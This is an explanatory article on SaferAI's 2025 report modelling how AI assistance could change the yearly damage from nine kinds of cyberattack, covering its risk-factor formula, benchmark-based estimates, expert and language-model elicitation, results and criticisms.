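# SaferAI's 2025 quantitative model of cybersecurity risk from AI misuse

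## What does the study measure, and how does it break down an attack?

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* is a technical report published in December 2025 by SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. It is cited as Barrett et al., after its first author, Steve Barrett. Several co-authors came from other organisations, including the research organisation RAND, the networking company Cisco, the AI security firm Irregular and the Alan Turing Institute. The report presents nine models, each of one kind of cyberattack, and uses them to estimate how much damage attackers would do each year with and without AI.

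The baseline is the estimated risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. The uplift is the change from that baseline when they do, usually given as a ratio. Barrett and colleagues count damage only in US dollars, which keeps the nine models comparable, but cyberattacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, including deaths when they hit critical infrastructure.

### The case against capability thresholds

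AI companies already test their models for dangerous skills. In documents called safety frameworks, they commit to adding safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. OpenAI, for instance, set one threshold at the point where a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats.

People can disagree about what "meaningful" means, and a company can quietly reinterpret it when the threshold becomes inconvenient. Even a precise threshold would measure the wrong thing. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat a capability as a source of risk. In their account, a test score is an input to a risk model, since it doesn't show who the attackers are, whom they target or how the harm happens. A company that knows only that its model has crossed the threshold cannot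 tell how much damage to expect, or how much of that damage a given safeguard would prevent.

SaferAI wants risk estimates that could turn out to be false. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that anyone can check a forecast of a tenfold rise in damages against later loss figures, while almost any outcome is consistent with a forecast that damages will rise "significantly". Regulators can also use numerical estimates to set limits. For example, the US aviation authority requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

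GovAI, a separate research institute, noticed the same gap. Its paper *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* starts from the observation that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber skills might lead to harm. GovAI's researchers modelled self-spreading, data-destroying malware like WannaCry and NotPetya, which is not among SaferAI's nine attacks.

### The nuclear precedent and the companion papers

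SaferAI takes its precedent from nuclear power. American regulators at first argued qualitatively that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident, with effectively no consequences outside the plant. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then needed to estimate probabilities to argue that such an accident was unlikely enough.

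The Reactor Safety Study, known by its report number WASH-1400, supplied them in 1975. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had published it, partly rejected its findings. But its analysts had correctly traced much of the risk to seemingly minor events, while regulators were focused on spectacular failures. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 developed from such minor events. The Commission later adopted numerical benchmarks, including a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year.

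This argument gives good reason to write the numbers down, but less reason to believe the first set. Unlike a failed valve, an attacker studies the failure and tries again. Touzet and colleagues warn that a model will understate the chance of an eventual breach if it treats a hundred failed attempts as independent of the next one. They also surveyed five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with hard guarantees against the worst events. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for AI systems, whose inner workings even their developers do not fully understand.

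SaferAI released two companion papers alongside the cyber study. The first, by Touzet and colleagues, discusses the role of risk modeling in AI governance. The second, a methodology paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, sets out a six-step procedure meant to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well as cyberattacks.

Both followed a small pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), which covered one step of an attack on a large company, making and deploying malware. It asked cybersecurity experts how the step's chance of success would depend on the hardest exercise an AI could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Without AI the chance was 25%. The experts put it at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Only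 seven experts answered every question, two misread what they were estimating, and opinions diverged widely. The pilot showed little more than that the exercise was feasible. The December study extends the method from one step to whole attacks.

### Nine scenarios out of 560

Each risk scenario is one kind of attack, defined by the attacker, the target and the route of attack. Barrett and colleagues classify attackers on RAND's scale of operational capacity, which runs from OC1 to OC5. OC1 is an amateur who spends a few days and at most $1,000. OC2 is one to three people with about $10,000, and OC3 is about ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million. OC4 covers leading cyber-capable institutions, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

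The methodology paper's categories of attacker, target and route yield 560 combinations. Barrett and colleagues narrowed these down with four rules. They favoured attacks that have happened often and removed unrealistic pairings, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They also kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and dropped near-duplicates.

| Attacker | Target | Type of attack |
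|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Small and medium firms, regional banks | Phishing and invoice fraud |
| OC2 | Data-rich organisations such as clinics and law firms | Data theft and extortion, using bought credentials |
| OC2 | Small and medium firms | Phishing for access, which the attacker sells to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom and internet companies | Denial of service |
| OC3 | Small and medium firms (revenue $10–50 million) | Ransomware with data theft |
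| OC3 | Large firms (revenue $250 million–$1 billion) | Ransomware with data theft |
| OC4 | Regional electricity supplier (about 500,000 customers) | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Multi-state electricity supplier (7–9 million customers) | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Defence and aerospace contractors | Espionage with self-rewriting malware |

The two ransomware scenarios have the same attacker and the same route, and the two sabotage scenarios broadly do too. Within each pair, only the size of the target changes, and the quality of its defences changes with it. Barrett and colleagues paired the scenarios to see whether AI lowers the barrier to entry, so that a gang that used to attack small firms can attack large ones.

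The study leaves out attacks in which AI was expected to matter little, so an average over its nine scenarios would overstate AI's effect on cybercrime in general. The nine scenarios also don't cover all cyber risk. For example, the ransomware scenarios include only gangs that break in through a flaw in an internet-facing system.

### Four numbers and a chain of steps

Each model multiplies four risk factors:

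**expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack**

The first two factors could have been combined into one, the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues keep them separate because AI might affect either, by drawing newcomers into crime or by letting existing gangs work faster. Multiplying the four factors assumes they are independent, though in practice they would not be, since a more profitable attack attracts more attackers.

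Most of the model's detail is in the probability of success. Barrett and colleagues break this probability down using ATT&CK, a public catalogue kept by the US non-profit MITRE, which sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics. A tactic is an objective, such as initial access (getting in) or lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). For each tactic, the catalogue lists techniques, which are specific methods of achieving it.

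SaferAI considered the more traditional attack tree, which maps every route through one specific network, but rejected it because no single network represents a whole class of victims and there is almost no data at that level of detail.

A model includes a tactic only if failing at it would make the attack fail. The ransomware scenario for small and medium firms leaves out keeping a long-term foothold, since a fast gang can do without one. It also leaves out evading defences, because the success probabilities for the other steps already account for it. The scenario includes scouting and preparation but sets their chance of success at 100%, because it treats failure at these steps as fewer attempts.

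The attacker must then succeed at every remaining tactic, so the model multiplies their probabilities:

P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is success at the first tactic, and P(s₂ | s₁) is the chance of succeeding at the second given success at the first. Each probability is conditioned only on the previous tactic, because an attacker can't reach a later tactic without succeeding at all the earlier ones. The model treats each tactic as either a success or a failure and gives it one probability, even if the attacker has to repeat it many times during the attack. The authors accept these large simplifications to have fewer numbers to estimate.

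Where they split a tactic into techniques, they combine these in one of three ways. Take two independent techniques that work 50% and 60% of the time:

- **AND:** the attacker needs both, and the chance is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.
- **OR:** either will do and the attacker can try both, which gives 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 80%.
- **CHOICE:** either will do but the attacker can try only one, so the chance lies between 50% and 60%, depending on which one attackers pick.

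The study usually keeps tactics whole instead of splitting them into smaller parts. It does this for state attackers in particular, to avoid inventing detail about methods that outsiders rarely know.

### Building the baseline

For the baseline, Barrett and colleagues collected figures from law enforcement, government cybersecurity agencies, security vendors, consultancies and the trade press. Most of the data cover the two or three years before the study, when few attackers made serious use of AI. The data are incomplete because victims and criminals both publish selectively. Calculating a success rate requires counts of both successful and failed attacks, but the statistics capture only some of the successes and very few of the failures.

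A cybersecurity expert then reviewed each model in full, and Murray and colleagues typically accepted the suggested changes. They tested this safeguard once by giving one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasoning. The reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that the genuine estimates are accurate, since those could be wrong in ways that no expert has the data to notice.

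The study prints one baseline in full, for ransomware against small and medium firms. These are its estimates for the tactics that can fail, with the 5th and 95th percentiles as the range:

| Tactic | What the attacker must do | Most likely | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Privilege escalation | Gain administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
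| Discovery | Find the important systems and data | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Spread to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather data worth stealing | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Keep contact with the malware | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the victim's systems | 80% | 60–90% |

Each step in the table has at least a 50% chance of success, but the attacker has only a 6.4% chance of completing all of them. AI could raise that overall chance more by helping with some steps than with others. Making collection certain to succeed would raise it by about a ninth, while doing the same for execution would double it.

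For the number of attackers, the authors started from roughly 700 ransomware affiliates, the groups that carry out attacks with software rented from larger criminal operators. They took about 200 of these to be ten-person OC3 gangs, then kept the 40% that target firms of this size, the 40% that both steal and encrypt data, and the 29% that get in by exploiting a software flaw. About ten gangs remain. Each makes an estimated 200 attempts a year. A successful attack costs the victim $815,000: $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in ransom, the latter being an average payment of $550,000 multiplied by the 30% of victims who pay. With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the baseline comes to:

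**10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

That amounts to 2,000 attempts and 128 successful attacks.

The estimated number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40, which alone moves the total from about $10 million to $410 million. The 200 attempts are a compromise between three figures: 150 from the working capacity of a ten-person team, 350 from known successes per criminal, and 400 from the income such a gang would need to keep going. The two higher figures are based on an assumed success rate of about 10%. With SaferAI's own rate of 6.4%, they would be roughly 550 and 625, both above its upper bound of 500.

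SaferAI checked its ransom estimate against worldwide income. If every affiliate earned as much per person as these gangs, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. The figures are fairly close, but the check covers only ransoms. Recovery costs make up four fifths of the damage, and the estimate for them is probably too high because it relies on a survey by the security company Sophos that asked firms about their most significant attack.

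Errors like these affect the dollar totals more than the uplift. If the true number of gangs is half the estimate, both sides of the uplift ratio shrink in proportion, provided that whoever estimated the effect of AI scaled up from the same baseline. The $102 million is also a hand calculation from the most likely values. For their comparisons with AI-assisted attackers, Barrett and colleagues instead simulated each model many times over the full ranges of values and averaged the results. A few very costly combinations can raise that average well above the most likely case.

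## How does a benchmark score become an estimate of added risk?

To estimate the uplift, SaferAI needs to know how each risk factor would change if attackers had an AI of a given ability, which almost nobody has measured. Trials that compare people's performance with and without AI would give the most direct evidence. But Murray and colleagues note that these trials are expensive, and that each result applies to one AI model and soon goes out of date. It would also be impossible to run a realistic trial with a state espionage unit.

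Barrett and colleagues use benchmark results as key risk indicators, or measurable signs of AI ability. Experts estimate each risk factor for several levels of benchmark performance. When a new AI model comes out, anyone can look up its score and find the estimated risk without going back to the experts. The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting around its safeguards or by modifying a model with downloadable weights.

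### Cybench and BountyBench

SaferAI considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks. It wanted ones that researchers already trusted, that tested relevant skills and that the best AI models had not yet mastered. It also needed tasks it could rank by difficulty, and fixed scoring, so that a given score would always mean the same thing. Most candidates failed because they consist of multiple-choice questions, which do not resemble a real attack, or use a language model to grade the answers.

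SaferAI kept two benchmarks. Cybench, which it had already used in its pilot, has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, covering areas such as cryptography, web security and forensics. BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them, and tests whether an AI can detect, exploit or patch each one. The study uses the detection results because detection is the hardest of the three tasks.

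Cybench lists the time the fastest human team took to solve each task, which is a rough guide to difficulty because a tedious task can take a long time without being hard. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank its 47 tasks in four ways. The model scored each task's difficulty, estimated how long a person would need, repeatedly picked the easiest remaining task, and repeatedly picked the hardest. SaferAI merged the four lists with a Borda count, a voting method that adds up each task's positions. Human experts ranked tasks as a check, and Murray and colleagues report a high correlation with the automated ranking.

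Each risk factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. In the scenario of ransomware against small and medium firms, Barrett and colleagues divide them like this:

| Benchmark | Risk factors it informs |
|---|---|
| BountyBench | Initial access, execution, privilege escalation, number of attackers, attempts per attacker |
| Cybench | Lateral movement, impact, chance that the victim pays, size of the ransom, recovery cost |

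BountyBench generally covers the exploitation of working software, and Cybench covers cryptography and creative use of tools. Some of the estimates are poorly matched to these benchmarks. Cybench informs the ransom estimates because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an AI could encrypt a victim's files, but SaferAI concedes that ransom size may have little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, even though two of the nine scenarios start with phishing.

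### Turning a score into a level

Experts can't give an estimate for every possible combination of solved tasks, so the study, like the pilot, describes an AI's ability by the hardest task it can solve. It assumes that the AI can solve all the easier tasks too, although in practice AIs sometimes fail an easier task and solve a harder one.

The best BountyBench result that SaferAI had in October 2025 came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the o3 model at its high setting. Codex solved five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in difficulty. Barrett and colleagues add up these ranks, then count upwards from the easiest task for as long as the running total stays below that sum:

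- 3 + 5 + 29 + 35 + 41 = 113
- 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105
- 1 + 2 + … + 15 = 120, which is too high

They therefore treat Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Codex actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three harder tasks. By the same rule, an AI that solved only the hardest task, number 47, would count as able to solve the nine easiest.

This could understate the danger, since an attacker may gain more from one difficult vulnerability than from a dozen simple ones. Codex solved task 41 but failed most of the easiest 14, which also casts doubt on whether the ranking reflects what is difficult for an AI.

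Two further errors work in opposite directions. SaferAI told its experts that an AI "can solve" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten, but Codex had three attempts at each task, so its score makes it look too reliable. The study also relied on the results published with BountyBench in May 2025, because the leaderboard had none for newer models. Those results understate AI ability in late 2025, the period the study was estimating.

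For Cybench, SaferAI used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 (55%) of the 37 tasks Anthropic ran. SaferAI counted the five untested tasks in the benchmark's public code as failures, for a score of 20 out of 42, and treated the model as able to solve the 20 easiest.

The last step is to match these cut-offs to tasks that the experts had assessed. The LLM estimators, language models prompted to answer as cybersecurity experts, worked with ten tasks from each benchmark, and the human experts worked with five. The late-2025 level ("state of the art" in the study) corresponds to the hardest assessed task within the cut-off. The saturated level corresponds to a hypothetical AI that solves every task used in the risk models.

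| Level | Cybench task (rank out of 42) | BountyBench task (rank out of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Late-2025, human experts | Primary Knowledge (11) | librechat (16) |
| Late-2025, LLM estimators | Labyrinth Linguist (19) | paddle (14) |
| Saturated | Randsubware (38) | pytorch (47) |

One entry appears to be a slip. Barrett and colleagues write that librechat ranks 13th, just inside the cut-off of 14. But several BountyBench tasks come from the librechat software, and the experts assessed a different one from the task ranked 13th. The task they assessed ranks 16th in both the full ranking and the list of sampled tasks, so it is too hard to qualify. Under the study's rule, the human experts' level should have dropped to the agentscope task, which ranks third.

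Librechat is arguably the better choice anyway, since 16 is much closer to 14 than 3 is. Still, the human estimates for this level describe an AI slightly stronger on BountyBench than the rule allows. On Cybench, the human experts had an easier task than the LLM estimators. The fastest human team solved the experts' task in 11 minutes but needed 43 minutes for the LLM estimators' task. The two groups therefore assessed slightly different AIs.

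The baseline has a similar problem at the bottom of the scale, because it assumes an AI that can't solve even the easiest task used. SaferAI supports this assumption by citing OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. That score is low but not zero, and some of the baseline data come from around that time.

### What the human experts did

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium firms. The study followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a structured method of expert elicitation. The experts first made their estimates alone, then discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. After the workshop, they gave their final estimates.

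Murray and colleagues give the general form of the question: "If an LLM could perform all tasks up to task X ..." Event Y might be a ransomware gang getting into a small firm's network. SaferAI encouraged the experts to think about what else such an AI could probably do, beyond the skill that task X tests. This is hard, because the experts have to infer an AI's general ability from one exercise and then judge how much that ability would help a criminal.

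For each question, the experts gave four numbers: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Choosing the range before stating their confidence is meant to reduce overconfidence, which people tend to show when they have to produce a range for a fixed level of confidence.

With ten risk factors and five tasks for each, every expert had to give 50 estimates, or 200 numbers, along with reasons. To limit the number of estimates, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success in the baseline. In this scenario, that excluded discovery, collection, command and control, and exfiltration. Each of these steps has little room to improve, but if AI made all four certain to succeed, the chance of completing the attack would rise by about 70%. The model can't account for this increase.

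The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that price, all nine scenarios would have cost around $90,000, which is not much for a question this important. It would be harder to find enough people who understand both AI and cybercrime and have weeks to spare.

### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI relied on LLM estimators. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model whose Cybench score helps to define the late-2025 level, and gave it five personas:

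- a defensive security specialist
- a malware analyst
- an AI security researcher
- a threat intelligence analyst
- a specialist in security standards and compliance

Each persona came with a background, a way of working and a stated bias. The compliance specialist, for example, was "risk-averse".

The prompts instructed the language model to first identify the skills a benchmark task required and how an AI with those skills could help an attacker. The model then had to set a plausible range for the risk factor, check for over- and under-confidence, describe what its estimate would imply in practice, and give its final numbers. Barrett and colleagues used a single round of estimation because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates. One cybersecurity expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

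*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a later paper that also proposes estimating risk with language models, argues that the models may have learned enough from technical literature and threat reporting to give useful probabilities when they receive the same evidence as human experts. Researchers can also afford to generate thousands of these estimates and can update them quickly as threats change, and other researchers can reproduce and audit them.

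Unlike five experts, the five personas all come from the same model, with the same training data and presumably the same blind spots, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The choice of personas may also matter. Murray and colleagues illustrate the method with a "red team operator", someone who breaks into companies' systems to test them, but none of the five personas in the cyber study has that job.

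SaferAI tested the estimators before using them widely. They could recognise the difficulty of Cybench tasks from the descriptions, and their estimates moved in the right direction when SaferAI changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Their estimates from the same AI's Cybench and BountyBench results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. These tests are useful checks on consistency, but they can't show that the estimates are accurate, because there are no real-world figures to compare them with.

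### From estimates to a range of damages

Barrett and colleagues turn each estimate into a probability distribution because, as with the baseline, multiplying the most likely values would miss the effect of a few very costly combinations.

For probabilities they use a beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. For quantities such as the number of attackers they use a PERT distribution, a version of the beta that runs from a minimum *a* to a maximum *b* and peaks at the most likely value, or mode, *m*. Its mean is:

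**mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6**

The baseline number of ransomware gangs, for example, is most likely 10, with an estimated range of 1 to 40. If 1 and 40 were hard limits, the mean would be (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6 = 13.5, about a third higher than the mode. In practice, the limits *a* and *b* lie further out, because SaferAI fits them so that the range from 1 to 40 contains the true number with the stated confidence.

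The study then combines the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the program picks one expert, draws a random value for every risk factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for yearly damage. Mixing experts' answers within a run would cancel out much of their disagreement and make the total look more certain than it is, because an expert who expects AI to help attackers at one step will often expect it to help at others.

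The result is a range of possible values for *expected* yearly damage. It reflects how unsure the experts are about the average and leaves out variation from year to year. The 95th percentile is therefore a high estimate of average yearly damage, not the damage to expect in the worst year out of 20.

For the ransomware scenario, Barrett and colleagues print the LLM estimators' values after 100,000 runs. Here are two of the factors, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

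| Risk factor | Baseline | Late-2025 level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of initial access | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Number of gangs | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |

Based on the most likely values, better initial access would raise the damage by about 10% at the late-2025 level and 28% at the saturated level, if nothing else changed. These increases are small compared with the uncertainty. At the late-2025 level, the bottom of the range for initial access is lower than in the baseline.

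SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each quantity to the ones it depends on. A user can enter a benchmark score, or a spread of scores if it's unclear which AI the attackers have, and get the distribution of damage. The model can't answer some questions about an attack because it conditions each tactic only on success at the previous one. For example, a defender who has just stopped an attacker from moving through a computer network couldn't use it to work out how likely the attacker was to have gained administrator rights.

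The network also still assumes that risk factors are independent once the benchmark score and the expert are fixed. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that AI will double both the chance of success and the number of attackers, or change neither. Expected damage would then be 2.5 times the baseline, the average of 1 and 4. A model that draws the two factors separately would underestimate it at 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the baseline. If defenders responded to more frequent attacks by improving their security, the model would instead overestimate the damage. Experts can account for such links because the same people estimate every factor, but the model doesn't require them to.

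### Would it be better to ask about total damage?

After SaferAI posted a summary of the study on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter called Fabien questioned whether the study should break the problem down at all. Fabien suspected that experts would give better estimates if SaferAI told them everything an AI model could do and asked directly for the yearly damage. Multiplying narrow estimates leaves out effects that could change the answer completely. For example, profitable attacks attract more attackers, while heavy losses push companies to improve their defences. Governments might also step in, and defenders can use AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities.

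Jakub Kryś, a co-author of the study, replied that experts in the workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about. He also cited a textbook on expert judgement, which refers to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. He acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to this kind of model, and that SaferAI might lose whatever it gains from narrow questions when it combines the answers.

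SaferAI wants to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is, so that defenders can decide what to protect and researchers what to test. A single estimate of total damage doesn't show where the risk comes from.

Kryś largely agreed with the criticism about independence. Statistical tools called copulas could link the factors, but experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might do more harm than good.

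Fabien doubted that agreement on narrow questions is a reason to prefer them. Fabien argued that if experts agree about each step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and SaferAI would hide that disagreement by choosing one way to combine them. SaferAI answered that people who disagree about the total may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions help to rule this out. But Murray and colleagues had made nearly the opposite point in the methodology paper, warning that experts may picture different methods when they estimate a narrow step. The combined figures then wouldn't describe any coherent attack, whereas experts asked about the overall outcome are all estimating the same thing.

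*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* directly asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several specified abilities. Such an estimate can account for any effect the expert thinks of, including how criminals and governments would react. But the fivefold increase alone doesn't show which effects the experts considered or which part of the process a safeguard should target.

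SaferAI's approach is clearly better for comparing the steps of an attack. Fabien's objection is hard to dismiss when estimating the total risk, because the reactions of attackers and defenders could easily change the total more than a few percentage points at any one step would. SaferAI said it would like to ask experts about both the individual steps and the total, then use their direct estimates of the total to correct the detailed model, but it had not yet had the time or money.

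## How much did the study estimate that AI adds to cyber risk?

Expected yearly damage is higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers use AI at the late-2025 level. It is lower in the other two, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, probably more because of the estimation method than because of AI. Barrett and colleagues find that risk at the saturated level is well above the late-2025 level.

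Risk from amateur phishing rises the most at the late-2025 level. The LLM estimators' rationale was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests these skills, so the study's largest increase depends more on the language model's prior knowledge of AI than on benchmark results.

Except in phishing, the estimates show no clear link between attackers' skill and the uplift they get from AI. In some scenarios, the estimators expected AI to make little difference until it could overcome a particular obstacle. For sabotage of a large electricity supplier, they consistently wrote that late-2025 AI could not give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could.

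### The ransomware scenario in dollars

The study shows most of its ratios only as bar charts, but it gives the LLM estimators' numbers for ransomware against small and medium firms. At the late-2025 level, the most likely value for expected yearly damage is $103 million, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. At the saturated level, it is $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

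The hand-calculated baseline of $102 million can't be compared directly with the $103 million estimate for AI at the late-2025 level. The baseline multiplies the most likely value of each risk factor, while the $103 million is the peak of the simulated distribution of totals. That peak can be far lower than the product of the most likely values, because a few low draws are enough to make the whole product small. The same problem affects the chance of a successful attack, which has a baseline of 6.4% and a simulated peak of 1.6% at the late-2025 level, even though the most likely value rose for every step that the estimators assessed.

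It is fairer to multiply the most likely values at all three levels. The table below does this with the study's printed figures, using baseline values for the steps that the estimators did not assess.

| Risk factor | Baseline | Late-2025 level | Saturated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 13.2% |
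| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| **Expected yearly damage, relative to baseline** | **1** | **2.4** | **5.3** |

These ratios are only a rough guide to the study's own, which compare simulated averages instead of most likely values.

The ranges are very wide. At the late-2025 level, the top of the range for yearly damage is about 200 times the bottom, while the estimated effect of AI is a factor of two or three. Much of this uncertainty is about ransomware itself, including uncertainty about how many gangs there are, and would remain even if AI had no effect.

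### More successful attacks, more attacks, larger targets

Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the increase in an attack's chance of success:

**efficacy uplift = chance of success with AI / baseline chance of success**

Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks:

**volume uplift = (attackers × attempts per attacker, with AI) / (attackers × attempts per attacker, baseline)**

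With the most likely values in the ransomware table, efficacy uplift is about 1.6 at the late-2025 level and 2.1 at the saturated level. Volume uplift at those levels is about 1.3 and 2.2.

Late-2025 AI improves efficacy in seven of the nine scenarios, all except data theft with bought credentials and state espionage. Efficacy is higher at the saturated level than with late-2025 AI in every scenario except espionage, where it hardly changes. Volume rises most in amateur phishing and data theft at both levels. Late-2025 AI therefore increases the total risk in the data theft scenario, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

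Target uplift means attackers who used to go after small victims can now attack larger, better-defended ones. Barrett and colleagues assess it by comparing the numbers of attackers and successful attacks within the two pairs of scenarios, rather than with a formula.

The ransomware pair shows no clear target uplift. As AI improves, more gangs attack small firms and their successful attacks increase sharply. The number of gangs attacking large firms barely changes, and their successful attacks increase only modestly. The results for electricity suppliers are mixed. The number of groups attacking the large supplier grows relative to the number attacking the small one, especially between the late-2025 and saturated levels, but successful attacks increase less against the large supplier.

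This is weak evidence either way, because the models are poorly suited to the question. The estimators assessed the number of attackers separately for each scenario, so no model accounts for gangs moving from small firms to large ones. The method also fails when AI makes a new pairing of attacker and target possible. If no amateurs currently attack nuclear facilities, the baseline is zero, and the increase can't be expressed as a ratio.

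### Which risk factors matter most

Barrett and colleagues divide the uplift among the four risk factors using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. Each factor's share is the average difference it makes when the factors are changed from their baseline values to their AI values one at a time, in every possible order.

The order usually matters when factors multiply. Doubling the number of attackers adds more damage if their chance of success has already gone up. Barrett and colleagues avoid this by working with the logarithm of total risk, which turns the product into a sum. Each factor's contribution is then simply:

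**contribution = ln(average value with AI / average baseline value)**

The study converts each contribution to a percentage by dividing it by the sum of all four, ignoring minus signs in that sum. A factor that falls when attackers use AI gets a negative percentage.

Applied to the most likely values in the ransomware table, this method gives the following shares:

| Risk factor | Late-2025 level | Saturated level |
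|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 57% | 44% |
| Number of gangs | 21% | 34% |
| Damage per successful attack | 13% | 9% |
| Attempts per gang | 8% | 13% |

No factor dominates across the nine scenarios. A factor that drives the increase in risk in one scenario can be insignificant or even fall in another. The only consistent result is that the number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor. The LLM estimators' rationale was that more frequent attacks would raise the risk of police detection and require infrastructure that attackers lack.

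The percentages don't show how large the uplift is, because four factors would get 25% each whether they all doubled or all rose by 1%.

Barrett and colleagues also apply the method to the individual steps of an attack. Five ATT&CK tactics contribute most to the higher chance of success: execution, impact, initial access, lateral movement and privilege escalation. They single out the first three in their summary. The pattern varies by scenario. Initial access is one of the largest contributors in many scenarios at the late-2025 level, but its contribution is negative in others.

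In the scenario of ransomware against small and medium firms, these five tactics are the only technical steps for which SaferAI asked how AI would change the chance of success, so they were bound to rank highest there.

### How the bottlenecks shift

SaferAI used the human experts' estimates for the same ransomware scenario to find the steps where attackers are most likely to fail. It scored each step by the negative logarithm of the step's chance of success, scaled so that steps can be compared. A step that always succeeds scores zero, and less reliable steps score higher.

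Without AI, privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) is a bigger bottleneck than lateral movement (spreading to other machines). At the late-2025 level, lateral movement is the bigger bottleneck, because the experts expected AI to help much more with privilege escalation. Privilege escalation accounts for most of the increase in the overall chance of success at this level, and lateral movement for little of it. At the saturated level, the gains are more evenly spread. Initial access, previously the second-largest bottleneck, becomes less important, while privilege escalation and lateral movement become harder in comparison.

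The swap may be less meaningful than it looks. In the printed baseline, the most likely chance of success is 70% for privilege escalation and 65% for lateral movement, which would make lateral movement the bigger bottleneck from the start. SaferAI's order probably comes from averaging over the full ranges, since they go down to 25% for privilege escalation but only to 50% for lateral movement. The two steps are so close that a change in the experts' ranges could reverse the order even if their best guesses stayed the same.

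The LLM estimates also showed the largest gain at a different step, execution. Its most likely value rose from 50% to 61% at the late-2025 level, while the value for privilege escalation rose from 70% to 76%.

### Why AI appears to reduce risk in two scenarios

Barrett and colleagues give two explanations for the apparent falls in espionage and large-firm ransomware, and think that both contributed.

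One reason some risk estimates fell is that the LLM estimators argued current AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them. In the large-firm ransomware scenario, they made this argument specifically about the size of the ransom. In the espionage scenario, they applied it more widely, and all four risk factors fell at the late-2025 level. Because the model multiplies these factors, a 5% drop in each of the four would lower the total by about 19%.

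The friction of using AI is a weak reason to expect less damage. A gang or spy agency can stop using AI if it doesn't help, so access should reduce the group's success only if it misjudges how useful AI is. The estimators acknowledged that a top state unit could probably limit the friction.

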